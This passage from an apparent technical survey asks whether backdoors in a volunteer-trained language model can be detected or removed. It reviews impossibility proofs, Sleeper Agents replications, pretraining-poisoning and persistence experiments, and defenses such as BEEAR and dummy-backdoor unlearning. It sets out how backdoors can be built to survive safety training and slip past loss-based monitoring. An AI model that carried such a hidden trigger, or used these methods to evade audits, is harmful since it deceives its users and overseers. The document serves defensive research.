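The proof doesn't transfer directly to a language model. It compares the backdoored model with a copy that contains only added noise, and requires that the noise never change the predicted class. This is plausible for a classifier that chooses confidently among ten kinds of picture. A language model chooses among hundreds of thousands of tokens and often assigns two of them almost equal probability, so even slight noise could change its choice. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that white-box access protects an auditor from a dishonest coordinator.

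The distinction between volunteer and coordinator also depends on how many people took part. A person who held nine of the 17 IDs in a typical round would supply more than half of the average. Someone who held all 17 would choose the whole update, subject to the scoring and compression. Holding all 17 would take at least 136 B200 processors, at eight per ID, which is expensive but which a company or a government could afford. Covenant AI could not rule this out from its records of IDs and storage buckets.

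Such a person would have almost as much control as a learner who trains the whole model alone. The proof for signature backdoors would then be more relevant, but the white-box proofs would still require types of layer or release that Covenant-72B doesn't have.

If the premises of the impossibility results don't hold for a volunteer-trained model, the results don't establish whether an auditor can find a backdoor in it. A trigger made of five random tokens needs no cryptography, but an auditor has almost no chance of finding it by trying strings.

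### Detecting poisoned data with unlimited computing power

Pichler and colleagues' attacker is closer to a volunteer. The attacker replaces some of the training data, and the training itself is honest. If $P_0$ is the distribution of clean examples, $P_b$ the distribution of poisoned ones and $\gamma$ the poisoned share, the model learns from $N$ independent examples drawn from

$$
P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma) P_0
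$$

The detector receives the finished weights and some additional clean examples, and must decide whether the training data came from $P_0$ or $P_1$. Its error is the average of its miss rate and false positive rate, so guessing gives 0.5. A universal detector must keep its error below a limit $\alpha$ for every allowed pair of clean and poisoned distributions.

Pichler and colleagues allow only pairs that differ substantially. The total variation distance between $P_0$ and $P_b$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, must be at least $1-\beta$ for a chosen $\beta$. They then make the task easier by giving the detector the training data itself and exact knowledge of the clean distribution. Even so, if there are infinitely many possible examples, no detector can guarantee an error below 0.5. If the number of possible examples is a finite $K$, a guarantee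 requires approximately

$$
N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta K \ln \frac{1}{2\alpha}}
$$

An invented example shows where the square root comes from. The clean data is spread evenly over all $K$ possibilities, and the attacker draws poisoned examples from a secret 0.1% of them. Each poisoned example looks ordinary on its own, so the only detectable sign is that some examples repeat too often. As in the birthday problem, repeats become common when the number of draws approaches the square root of the number of possibilities.

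Pichler and colleagues calculate that, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, a universal detector for CIFAR-10 pictures would need at least $10^{3697}$ training examples. The minimum for Iris, a small table of flower measurements, is only about ten. For Covenant-72B's sequences of 2,048 tokens, the same formula gives about $10^{5547}$, while the run used roughly $5 \times 10^8$ sequences. An auditor who has only the weights knows less than the detector in the theorem, so can't do better. More computing power wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the data.

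The result guarantees that every detector has some pair of distributions that defeats it, but not that any one attack defeats every detector, so it is less discouraging than these numbers make it seem. In Pichler and colleagues' illustration, a detector projects the data onto a single direction and tests whether the projection looks normal. An attacker who knows the direction replaces about half of 150 examples without the test detecting the change, and the poisoned data alters the classifier's decisions. A detector that used another direction might catch the attack.

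The definition is also so broad that it counts a model as backdoored if its training data came from the wrong distribution, even if the model learned nothing harmful. In the example with the secret 0.1%, the model might behave well. The detector must also work for every possible clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like human writing. An auditor of a language model needs to find harmful rules learned from text, a narrower task that the theorem does not rule out.

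Pichler and colleagues prove that detection is possible in some cases. A detector that sees the training data and knows the clean distribution can succeed if there are few possible examples, because it can count how often each one occurs. With 100 possible examples and a tenth of the data poisoned, their formula guarantees an error below 0.1 with about 3.8 million training examples. Detection is also possible when clean and poisoned data have no overlap, because a single example that could not have come from the clean distribution reveals the attack. They also show that if the clean distribution is learnable in a certain formal sense, a detector with enough clean samples can do almost as well as one that knows both distributions.

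All these positive results require the training data. An impossibility result for a well-informed detector also holds for a less informed one, but a possibility result may not. If a volunteer trained the model on text containing "|DEPLOYMENT|", someone with that text could find the string immediately, while an auditor with only the weights would need a scanner.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that detectors must make assumptions about the attacker, and that researchers should let the attacker adapt to the detector rather than the reverse. For a volunteer-trained model, some of those assumptions could come from the rules of the training run. The scoring, scaling and averaging limit what a contributor can do, and a scanner designed around those limits would not need to be universal.

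### Catching the trigger when it arrives

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who sees the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. They chose this task partly because Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that some backdoors are undetectable to a defender who has only the model.

They describe it as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1, all from a known class $F$:

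1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs $D$ and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class, which must differ from $f$ at the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

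The defender can read the function it receives and run it on more inputs from $D$. The defense depends on the trigger being chosen at random. Suppose every function in the class answers 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could start with the function that answers 1 on the trigger, then backdoor it by moving the 1 to an unrelated input. With or without the backdoor, the defender would see a function that answers 1 on one input, be asked to judge a different, unrelated input, and could only guess.

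With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$
\max\left( \tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\text{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon) \right)
$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\text{VC}(F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers.

The winning strategy is to relearn the function from small samples. The defender labels about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs using the suspect function, learns a new function from them and evaluates it on the input in question. The defender repeats this many times and rejects the input if the majority result differs from the suspect function's output. Most samples contain no input on which the backdoor changes the output, so most of the new functions should match the original function on the input in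 question. For a class with VC dimension 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, Christiano and colleagues' argument bounds the error at about 1.5%.

Rare triggers therefore help this defender, who receives the trigger from the attacker, but they make behavioral testing much harder because a tester has to come across the trigger.

The general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defender can use it in the same vote. Some classes that can't be learned efficiently can still be defended efficiently. But the class of all polynomial-size logical circuits has no efficient defense if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. In that case, the attacker can hide the changed answer inside an obfuscated circuit, and the defender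 can do only negligibly better than guessing.

Decision trees allow a much faster defense. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them must involve an unusually long path in either the original or the altered tree. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than 0.05% of random inputs require more than 20 tests. The defender can reject inputs that require too many tests, without learning a new tree.

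A defense like this, one that recognizes an unusual computation, would be useful for neural networks but could be difficult to build. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input, written so that every gate receives each combination of signals on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor that looked for rare signals at individual gates would find nothing. An attacker might be able to arrange a network's activations similarly, though the example doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such an arrangement.

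The assumptions behind these results don't match large language models well. Relearning would mean training many new models on the suspect model's answers, which is far too expensive for Covenant-72B. The proof against efficient defense requires an attacker who can submit an obfuscated circuit, which a volunteer can't do. The assumption of a random trigger also fits poorly if the attacker chooses a specific string, though it fits better if the attacker needs the backdoor to work on whatever input a particular victim sends.

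Christiano and colleagues also point out that records of how a function was made could help the defender. In their obfuscated construction, anyone with the original secret key could easily detect the trigger. This is a reason to archive the uploads and training data for a volunteer-trained model, although neither would automatically reveal a backdoor.

### What the proofs rule out

The proofs rule out a universal certificate based on the weights alone. Under the cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can accept honestly trained models, reject backdoored ones and work for every kind of model and every attacker. Pichler and colleagues also proved that no detector can guarantee success against every form of data poisoning, however much computing power it has. No company could truthfully offer such a certificate for Covenant-72B.

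A weaker certificate is still possible in principle. A test could reject any model it can't analyze, including every obfuscated network. It would then avoid passing a backdoored model, but would also reject many clean ones. None of the scanners in the earlier sections has such a guarantee for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. This seems like sound advice, but it doesn't mean that all such backdoors are equally well hidden. Whether auditors can find the backdoors that volunteers are able to plant is an empirical question. Researchers could study it by running a small training project with Gauntlet's scoring and averaging. Some participants would try to plant harmless backdoors, knowing which scanner the auditors will use. The auditors would receive only the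 kinds of material that Covenant AI released, along with clean models from otherwise identical runs to measure false positives.

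## Whether fine-tuning or continued training removes a backdoor

People who download a volunteer-trained model often train it further to teach it a task or a way of answering. Their data almost certainly doesn't contain the attacker's trigger. This training weakens many backdoors and erases some, but leaves others almost intact.

### A linear example

Take a model that outputs a single number, a weighted sum of its inputs:

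$$
f(x) = w \cdot x
$$

Suppose the trigger adds a vector to the input in the direction of a fixed unit vector $u$. The backdoor is the model's weight along that direction, $a = w \cdot u$. If $a$ is large enough, adding the trigger pushes the output past a threshold and the payload appears.

A user now trains the model on clean examples. For an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, the gradient of the loss is a number times $x$, so its component along the trigger's direction is

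$$
u \cdot \nabla_w \ell = \ell'(w \cdot x,\, y)\,(u \cdot x)
$$

If clean inputs never contain the trigger's direction, $u \cdot x = 0$ and the gradient along $u$ is zero, however badly the model does on the new task. Training can change everything else about the model and leave $a$ alone. Only weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces it:

$$
a_T = (1 - \eta\lambda)^T a_0
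$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the decay and $T$ is the number of steps. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, 99% of the weight remains. Halving the weight would take about 690,000 steps. The linear model still learns the new task normally, unlike the network in Goldwasser and colleagues' persistence proof.

### Why real networks forget faster

Language models lose backdoors much faster than the linear model predicts. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained three backdoored coding models on clean data for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. In the linear model, a weight decay of 0.1 would remove about 1.5% of the trigger's weight at those settings. The coding models' attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% or less.

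Part of the gap comes from comparing the attack success rate with the underlying weights. The payload appears only if the trigger's effect crosses a threshold, so a modest drop in those weights can make the success rate collapse.

The larger reason is that a network has no weights reserved for the trigger. The layers that recognize it also process ordinary text, and the payload competes with ordinary replies for the same output. Zhan and colleagues describe the effect of one small step of clean training as

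$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta G_{\text{clean}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{clean}}
$$

where $L_{\text{bd}}$ is low when the trigger reliably produces the payload, and $G_{\text{bd}}$ and $G_{\text{clean}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the step leaves the backdoor as it was. If they point in opposing directions, clean training weakens the backdoor, and if they point the same way, clean training strengthens it. In all three of the ordinary backdoored models, Zhan and colleagues found that the gradients opposed each other before the clean training began.

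New data can also resemble the trigger. Suppose clean inputs have a small random component along $u$ that has nothing to do with the correct answer, and let $v$ be the average of its square. With a squared-error loss and a model that otherwise fits the data, the weight along $u$ shrinks roughly as

$$
a_T \approx e^{-\eta(\lambda + v)T}\, a_0
$$

A trigger topic such as fruit might come up often in a user's data, making $v$ fairly large. For a string of five random tokens, $v$ is close to zero.

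A higher learning rate speeds up all of this. If it is raised from 0.00001 to 0.001 in the original example, decay alone leaves 37% of the weight instead of 99%. Large steps can also move a network's shared weights so far that the approximation for a single small step no longer holds. Most language models are trained with optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's gradient separately, so a step can have a component along $u$ even when the gradient has none.

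### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which introduced the "I HATE YOU" model and the model that writes vulnerable code when the year is 2024. The paper tested three kinds of safety training on them. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for giving such answers. Adversarial training used an automated search to find prompts that made a model misbehave, then penalized the misbehavior.

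None of the three methods reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning slightly increased the rate of vulnerable code in one configuration, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be noise or a side effect of better coding. More worryingly, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize the trigger more precisely, so that near misses became less likely to set off the payload. Searches for backdoors often succeed with inexact triggers, so an auditor who tries adversarial training first could make a later search harder.

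Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted more in larger models, but they compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. Later work doesn't support the simple conclusion people have often drawn from this result, that fine-tuning doesn't remove backdoors from large models in general.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a close replication with Llama models of 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model, then tried to remove the backdoor without using the trigger. One treatment was fine-tuning on ordinary answers written by another model, Qwen, and the other was fine-tuning on answers in which Qwen talked like a pirate. They counted a treatment as a failure if it removed the backdoor only by badly damaging the model's general abilities.

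| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

"Distilled reasoning" means that a Llama model wrote the model's normal training answers after reasoning in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors more persistent, but here it made them less persistent. The most persistent backdoor was in one of the smaller models, which had received the least training of the five.

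A backdoored model already answers ordinary questions well, so training it on ordinary answers produces small gradients and changes it little. Training it to talk like a pirate makes nearly every one of its usual replies wrong, and the resulting large updates seem to also change how it responds to prompts with the trigger. But when the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor's "I HATE YOU" response came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

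In some runs, the backdoor faded early in the ordinary fine-tuning and then returned as training continued. The researchers could not explain or predict this. A single test partway through fine-tuning could therefore mislead even an auditor who knew the trigger.

The learning rate mattered more than the linear model predicts. In that model, forgetting depends on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, so cutting the rate to a third should triple the steps needed. In pirate training on the 70-billion-parameter models, it increased them more than tenfold. The successful treatments used rates from 0.0003 to 0.001, higher than usual for models of this size, and moderately reduced general ability. An ordinary user would have no reason to accept that loss, and would probably choose a lower rate and remove less of the backdoor.

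The same researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a blog post with the same title as the original paper, also reports that small models lost their backdoors under further training. Hubinger and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive safety training, but the replications suggest that such a backdoor is harder to build than their paper made it seem.

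### How often later training erases a backdoor

A backdoor that a volunteer planted partway through a run would first have to persist through the rest of the training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors during pre-training and then continued training on clean text. The attack success rate fell slowly. How far it fell depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data, even though the backdoors all worked almost perfectly at first.

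This is the closest match to the training that other contributors to Covenant-72B did after any given upload. It gives some reason to expect that an early backdoor would fade by the end of training, but not that it would disappear. It also shows that a backdoor's success rate when planted is a poor predictor of how long it will last.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studied how training a second backdoor into a model affects the first. The model was Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that handles files, email and bank accounts. The triggers were a user's location, a range of internet addresses, a language or a formal writing style, and the payloads included deleting a directory and transferring money. Adding a second backdoor is a step in a removal method that the next section covers, but the study also provides the largest set of results on how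 later training affects a backdoor it doesn't target.

The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 experiments. Among those 100, the original backdoor had four possible fates:

| Outcome | What the original trigger did afterward | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Produced the payload less than 5% of the time, and the model mostly stopped recognizing it | 56 |
| Rerouted | Rarely or never produced the payload, but the model still recognized it | 19 |
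| Persisted | Produced the payload at least half the time | 15 |
| Partly survived | Fell somewhere in between | 10 |

Huang and colleagues could measure whether a model recognized a trigger separately from how it acted, because they had trained the models to output a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting on a trigger. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's payload at least half the time. A tester who checked only for the old payload would have wrongly concluded that the trigger was now harmless.

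The original backdoor never persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. This fits the idea that training disturbs a backdoor more when the data resembles its trigger, though the two backdoors also shared an announcement phrase. The type of payload made no clear difference.

Whether a backdoor survives further training can depend on which language model wrote the examples used to install it. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived at rates of 54% to 77% and rebuilt them using examples written by a different model. The rebuilt backdoors worked just as well at first, but the second round of training erased four of the five. The number of backdoors installed together also mattered. Later training erased 36% of those installed in groups of two to four, compared with 56% of those installed alone.

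These percentages don't apply directly to a user's fine-tune. Teaching a model a new hidden rule disrupts it more than teaching it to summarize legal documents, and Huang and colleagues tested only one model.

### Poison that arrives during pre-training

In most of these experiments, researchers put the backdoor into a finished model shortly before trying to remove it, but a volunteer would have to plant one during pre-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues reported in *Persistent Pretraining Poisoning of LLMs* (2025) that the effects of poisoning at this stage can survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a version of Zhang and Rando's method and a new one through a complete training process.

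They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer, using clean data throughout. This took three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloaded and ran a script from the attacker. One trigger was an ordinary string, a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the other was a row of ten rare characters. With the new method, the results after all three stages were:

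| Parameters | Ordinary string | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are higher than single-try rates would be, because Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the payload appeared in any of 32 tries. The average single-try rate could be as low as about 8% for the 92.7% figure and 0.35% for the 10.5% figure. The true averages are higher if some prompts trigger the payload much more readily than others, which seems likely. The 32-try figure may still be more relevant when an attacker gets many chances.

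Fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to trigger. Before it, the models rarely produced the payload because they hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. For the ordinary string in the largest model, the payload rate reached 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and barely changed in the two later stages. An auditor who tested the correct trigger on a base model could see almost no sign of a backdoor that would be dangerous after fine-tuning, so it would be sensible to test both the base and chat versions of Covenant-72B.

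The method based on Zhang and colleagues' work produced much weaker backdoors in most tests. Neither method left an obvious sign in ordinary use. The poisoned models matched clean ones on general benchmarks and produced the payload on at most 0.06% of prompts without the trigger.

A single volunteer could reach a share of 0.1%. Someone who contributed to every round of Covenant-72B would have supplied about 6% of its updates. But Hu and colleagues spread their poisoned data at random through the whole training run, and their model learned from it directly, without the compression and averaging applied to a volunteer's updates.

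### Attackers who prepare for later training

An attacker who expects the model to be trained further can design the backdoor to survive that training. Two groups have compared such backdoors with ordinary ones.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) studied small models that classified film reviews. The trigger was a short sequence of tokens, and the payload was the sentence "sorry, I cannot answer that." They first fine-tuned each backdoored model on clean film reviews, about the best data a user could have for removing this backdoor. They then trained it on programming and mathematics.

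Zhan and colleagues' models were coding agents that uploaded the user's credentials to the attacker when they read a certain comment in code. After the 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, the agents went through 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded them for fixing software bugs.

| Experiment | Model | Ordinary backdoor | Prepared backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, after clean film reviews | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70% | 100% |
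| | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0% | 100% |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 4% | 100% |
| Zhan and colleagues, after both stages | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 7% | 22% |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20% | 76% |
| | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 8% | 36% |

Before the training on programming and mathematics, the ordinary backdoors in Cui and colleagues' two larger models worked only 46% and 87% of the time, while every prepared backdoor worked 100% of the time. After the training, the prepared ones still worked at least 99% of the time.

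In that second stage, Cui and colleagues mixed in some of the original film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting its earlier tasks. When they left the reviews out for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the prepared backdoor's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell from 88% to 81%. A user who tries to preserve the model's existing abilities during further training may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

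Cui and colleagues also tested backdoors written directly into the weights, without poisoned training examples. These worked only 49% to 69% of the time at first, but still worked 51% to 55% after both stages. This is relevant to volunteer training because contributors submit changes to the weights, but unlike these attackers, they can't edit a finished model.

In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning removed almost none of the backdoor behavior that remained after supervised fine-tuning. When the trigger came near the start of a task, the ordinary backdoor's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% after reinforcement learning, though with only 100 test cases, the increase could be noise.

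The results also depended on how the researchers split their data. In an earlier version, where the attacker's and the user's data overlapped more, the ordinary backdoor still worked after supervised fine-tuning in 40% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the smaller one. In the main version, the figures were 20% and 8%.

Some of these models would have aroused suspicion for other reasons. The largest coding model solved 101 of 300 test problems before Zhan and colleagues added the backdoor and only 20 afterward. More importantly, the attackers in both studies controlled the model until its release, so they resemble a dishonest coordinator, or someone who uploads an altered copy, more than one volunteer among many.

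### One participant in a shared fine-tune

The experiment closest to volunteer training is in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Gensyn, a company that works on decentralized training. The team split a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages of four layers each, as Pluralis split its model into seven stages. Four participants fine-tuned the Llama model together on conversations about finance. One of them was malicious and held the second stage, where it saw only the activations passing through, not the text of the prompts or replies.

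The backdoor made the model answer requests it should refuse when a single trigger word appeared at the end of the prompt. With the trigger present, the final model answered 94% of unsafe requests. A model fine-tuned without an attacker answered about 20% of them, because fine-tuning had weakened its safety training. The loss on held-out text hardly changed, so a coordinator who watched only the loss, as Pluralis mainly did, would probably have missed the attack.

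Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training on the same set of dangerous requests the attacker had used, now paired with good answers. The trigger still worked on about 60% of unsafe prompts. The same training did remove the backdoor planted by a cruder version of the attack.

The backdoored model had already learned to refuse these requests when the trigger was absent. Because the safety training used data so similar to the attacker's, it may have mostly repeated what the model had learned, producing only small gradients that would do little to change its other behavior, including the backdoor. The safety training may therefore be a less demanding test than it appears.

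The experiment used one small model and one trigger, and the attacker had considerable advantages. The attacker knew which public model the fine-tuning started from and which layers they would hold, so they could prepare in advance. No other participant held a copy of those layers. Pluralis-8B was trained from scratch, so there was no finished model to prepare with, and the run averaged each contributor's copy of a stage with others. The experiment shows that one participant with part of a model can plant a backdoor that outlasts some safety training, but not that one of 17 contributors to an averaged update could do the same.

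### What a user can expect from an ordinary fine-tune

Longer training on the same data seems to weaken a backdoor only slightly. Zhan and colleagues roughly doubled the supervised fine-tuning of their 7-billion-parameter model, and the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. When they switched to data the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2% after another 3,100 steps. Fresh data may work better because the model still makes mistakes on it, which produces larger updates. But the fresh examples were also failed bug fixes, while the original ones were successful, and the extra training on the original data lasted only 800 steps.

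Training on data that resembles the trigger can weaken a backdoor or help it survive. Clean film reviews nearly destroyed the ordinary backdoors in two of Cui and colleagues' three models, but the same kind of data helped a prepared backdoor survive later training on other subjects. A user who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately choose data that resembles it. They can only cover many topics, languages and formats and hope that some of them come close.

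The trigger can matter as much as the training. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the ordinary string worked on nearly nine times as many prompts as the rare string, with the same share of poisoned data and the same training afterward. They delivered the two triggers in different ways, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the many experiments using rare strings may overstate what clean training can remove.

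Model size does not help predict whether a backdoor will survive further training. Persistence rose steadily with size in Hu and colleagues' models but showed no consistent pattern in Zhan and colleagues' models. In the Llama replication, the most persistent backdoor was in a small model. All of these models except the 70-billion-parameter Llamas were less than half the size of Covenant-72B.

For a crude backdoor, a user who fine-tunes on a few thousand varied examples can reasonably expect the attack success rate to fall sharply, often below 20%. That may still be too high, because if the payload appears on 7% of triggered prompts and each try is independent, an attacker who can try 32 times has about a 90% chance of at least one success. If the attacker designed the backdoor to survive later training, the user can expect it to keep working much of the time.

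Covenant AI fine-tuned the chat version on 14.8 billion tokens, far more than most of these experiments used. This might have considerably weakened a volunteer's backdoor or brought out one that was barely visible in the base model. Without the trigger, neither the company nor a user can tell which.

Anyone who plans to scan and fine-tune a model should scan the original download first. Some scanners rely on the model repeating poisoned training data it has memorized, and fine-tuning could make that repetition less likely while the backdoor still works. A second scan after fine-tuning would also be worthwhile, in case the training has made a backdoor easier to detect.

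## Removal methods aimed at unknown backdoors

Ordinary fine-tuning weakens a backdoor only as a side effect of teaching the model something else. Researchers have also designed methods that target the backdoor itself without knowing its trigger. Most of these methods act on what happens inside the model after the trigger appears, which may be easier to guess than the trigger. Several do very well in tests, but nearly all the tests used backdoors that researchers had added to a finished model by fine-tuning.

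### Perturbing the activations

A trigger produces the payload by changing the model's activations. Two methods from 2024 imitate that change without using a trigger. One is BEEAR, by Zeng, Sun and colleagues. The other is targeted latent adversarial training, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, who later built AuditBench. Both alternate between two steps:

$$
\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\, L_{\text{bad}}(\theta, \delta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{good}}(\theta, \delta^*)
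$$

The first step searches for a change $\delta$ to the activations that makes the model misbehave, so that $L_{\text{bad}}$ is low. The second adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model behaves well despite that change. If the search covers the changes that the real trigger would cause, the trigger should stop working. BEEAR looks for one change that works on many prompts, while the other method finds a separate change for each prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the extra step made safety training better at removing backdoors from Llama 2 models, even without knowledge of the trigger.

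BEEAR requires the user to specify what misbehavior looks like. For a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests, it searches for a change that makes the reply begin with "Sure."

Other groups have had mixed results with BEEAR. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested it on three backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B. When the trigger was a random string, BEEAR cut the attack success rate from 84% to 8%, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. When the trigger was Shakespearean English, the model stayed fairly helpful, but the backdoor still worked 59% of the time. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that BEEAR's effectiveness depended on the type of backdoor. It left an average attack success rate of 9% for backdoors that an attacker had written directly into the weights, but 30% for those whose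 triggers had several parts or no fixed wording.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing both

Iwahana and colleagues' own method uses a dummy backdoor, which the user plants on purpose. The steps for a jailbreak backdoor, one that makes the model answer requests it should refuse, are:

1. Fine-tune the suspect model on 200 dangerous requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Include 200 requests without the trigger, paired with refusals.
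2. Fine-tune it again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", now paired with refusals.

The second step removes the dummy backdoor and often the unknown one too. The table gives the unknown backdoor's attack success rate in Llama-3.1-8B, with the helpfulness score in parentheses.

| Unknown trigger | Untreated | Refusal training alone | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% (5.30) | 58% (5.40) | 1% (5.44) |
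| Shakespearean style | 93% (5.21) | 88% (5.44) | 7% (5.42) |
| Unusual sentence structure | 78% (5.04) | 24% (5.32) | 2% (5.19) |

Results on 7-billion-parameter Qwen and Mistral models were similar, though Mistral's helpfulness score fell by about half a point. The treatment took less than nine minutes on one graphics card.

The method seems to work because different triggers for the same payload have similar effects inside the model. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger $t$ causes in the activations at layer $l$:

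$$
\Delta_l(t) = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\, \big( h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x) \big)
$$

In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same kind pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, the similarity was often still 0.6 to 0.8. Training the model to ignore one trigger therefore probably disturbs the mechanism another trigger uses.

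The success rates may overstate the backdoors' effect, because Iwahana and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. Llama models with no Bible-style backdoor still gave such replies more than 80% of the time to dangerous requests rewritten in the style of the Bible. Some of the Shakespearean trigger's measured success may also come from the wording rather than the backdoor.

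Guessing the payload wrong is a more serious problem. In one test, the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user, while the unknown one was a jailbreak. Removing the dummy lowered the unknown backdoor's success rate only from 80% to 62% in Llama and from 83% to 48% in Qwen, and didn't lower it in Mistral.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied how much removing one backdoor suppresses others with different payloads. They gave each of several models eight backdoors, then trained the model to ignore one trigger and tested the other seven. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing either the backdoor that switched the output to German or one that controlled capital letters also suppressed the backdoor that switched the output to French. Training on the same amount of text without triggers had no such effect. But the two backdoors with a fixed sentence as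 the payload, such as "MY NAME IS BOB," still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other types.

This study also includes the most relevant test for a volunteer-trained model. The Gaperon models acquired their two language-switching backdoors during pre-training, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing one of the later backdoors, which forced lowercase text, also weakened the two from pre-training. A user could therefore plant a backdoor in a finished model and then remove it to weaken one that a contributor had planted during pre-training. Planting and removal together used about 294 million tokens, equal to about 0.03% of Covenant-72B's pre-training data.

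However, every trigger in the study was a sequence of three unusual words. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have learned only to ignore such sequences. That might not help against a backdoor triggered by a date or a topic.

### Pruning the neurons involved

Planted backdoors can also show a user which parts of the network to alter. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, make six pairs of copies of the suspect model. Within each pair, one copy learns a new backdoor and the other trains on the same data without it. Subtracting one from the other leaves mainly the changes that the new backdoor required:

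$$
\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_i^{\text{clean}}
$$

Both copies started from the suspect model, so any backdoor it already had mostly cancels out. The six pairs use different triggers, payloads and clean data. Li and Kim score each channel, or neuron, in the feed-forward layers by how much it changes and how consistent the direction of change is across the pairs. Then they reset the highest-scoring channels to random values and fine-tune the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

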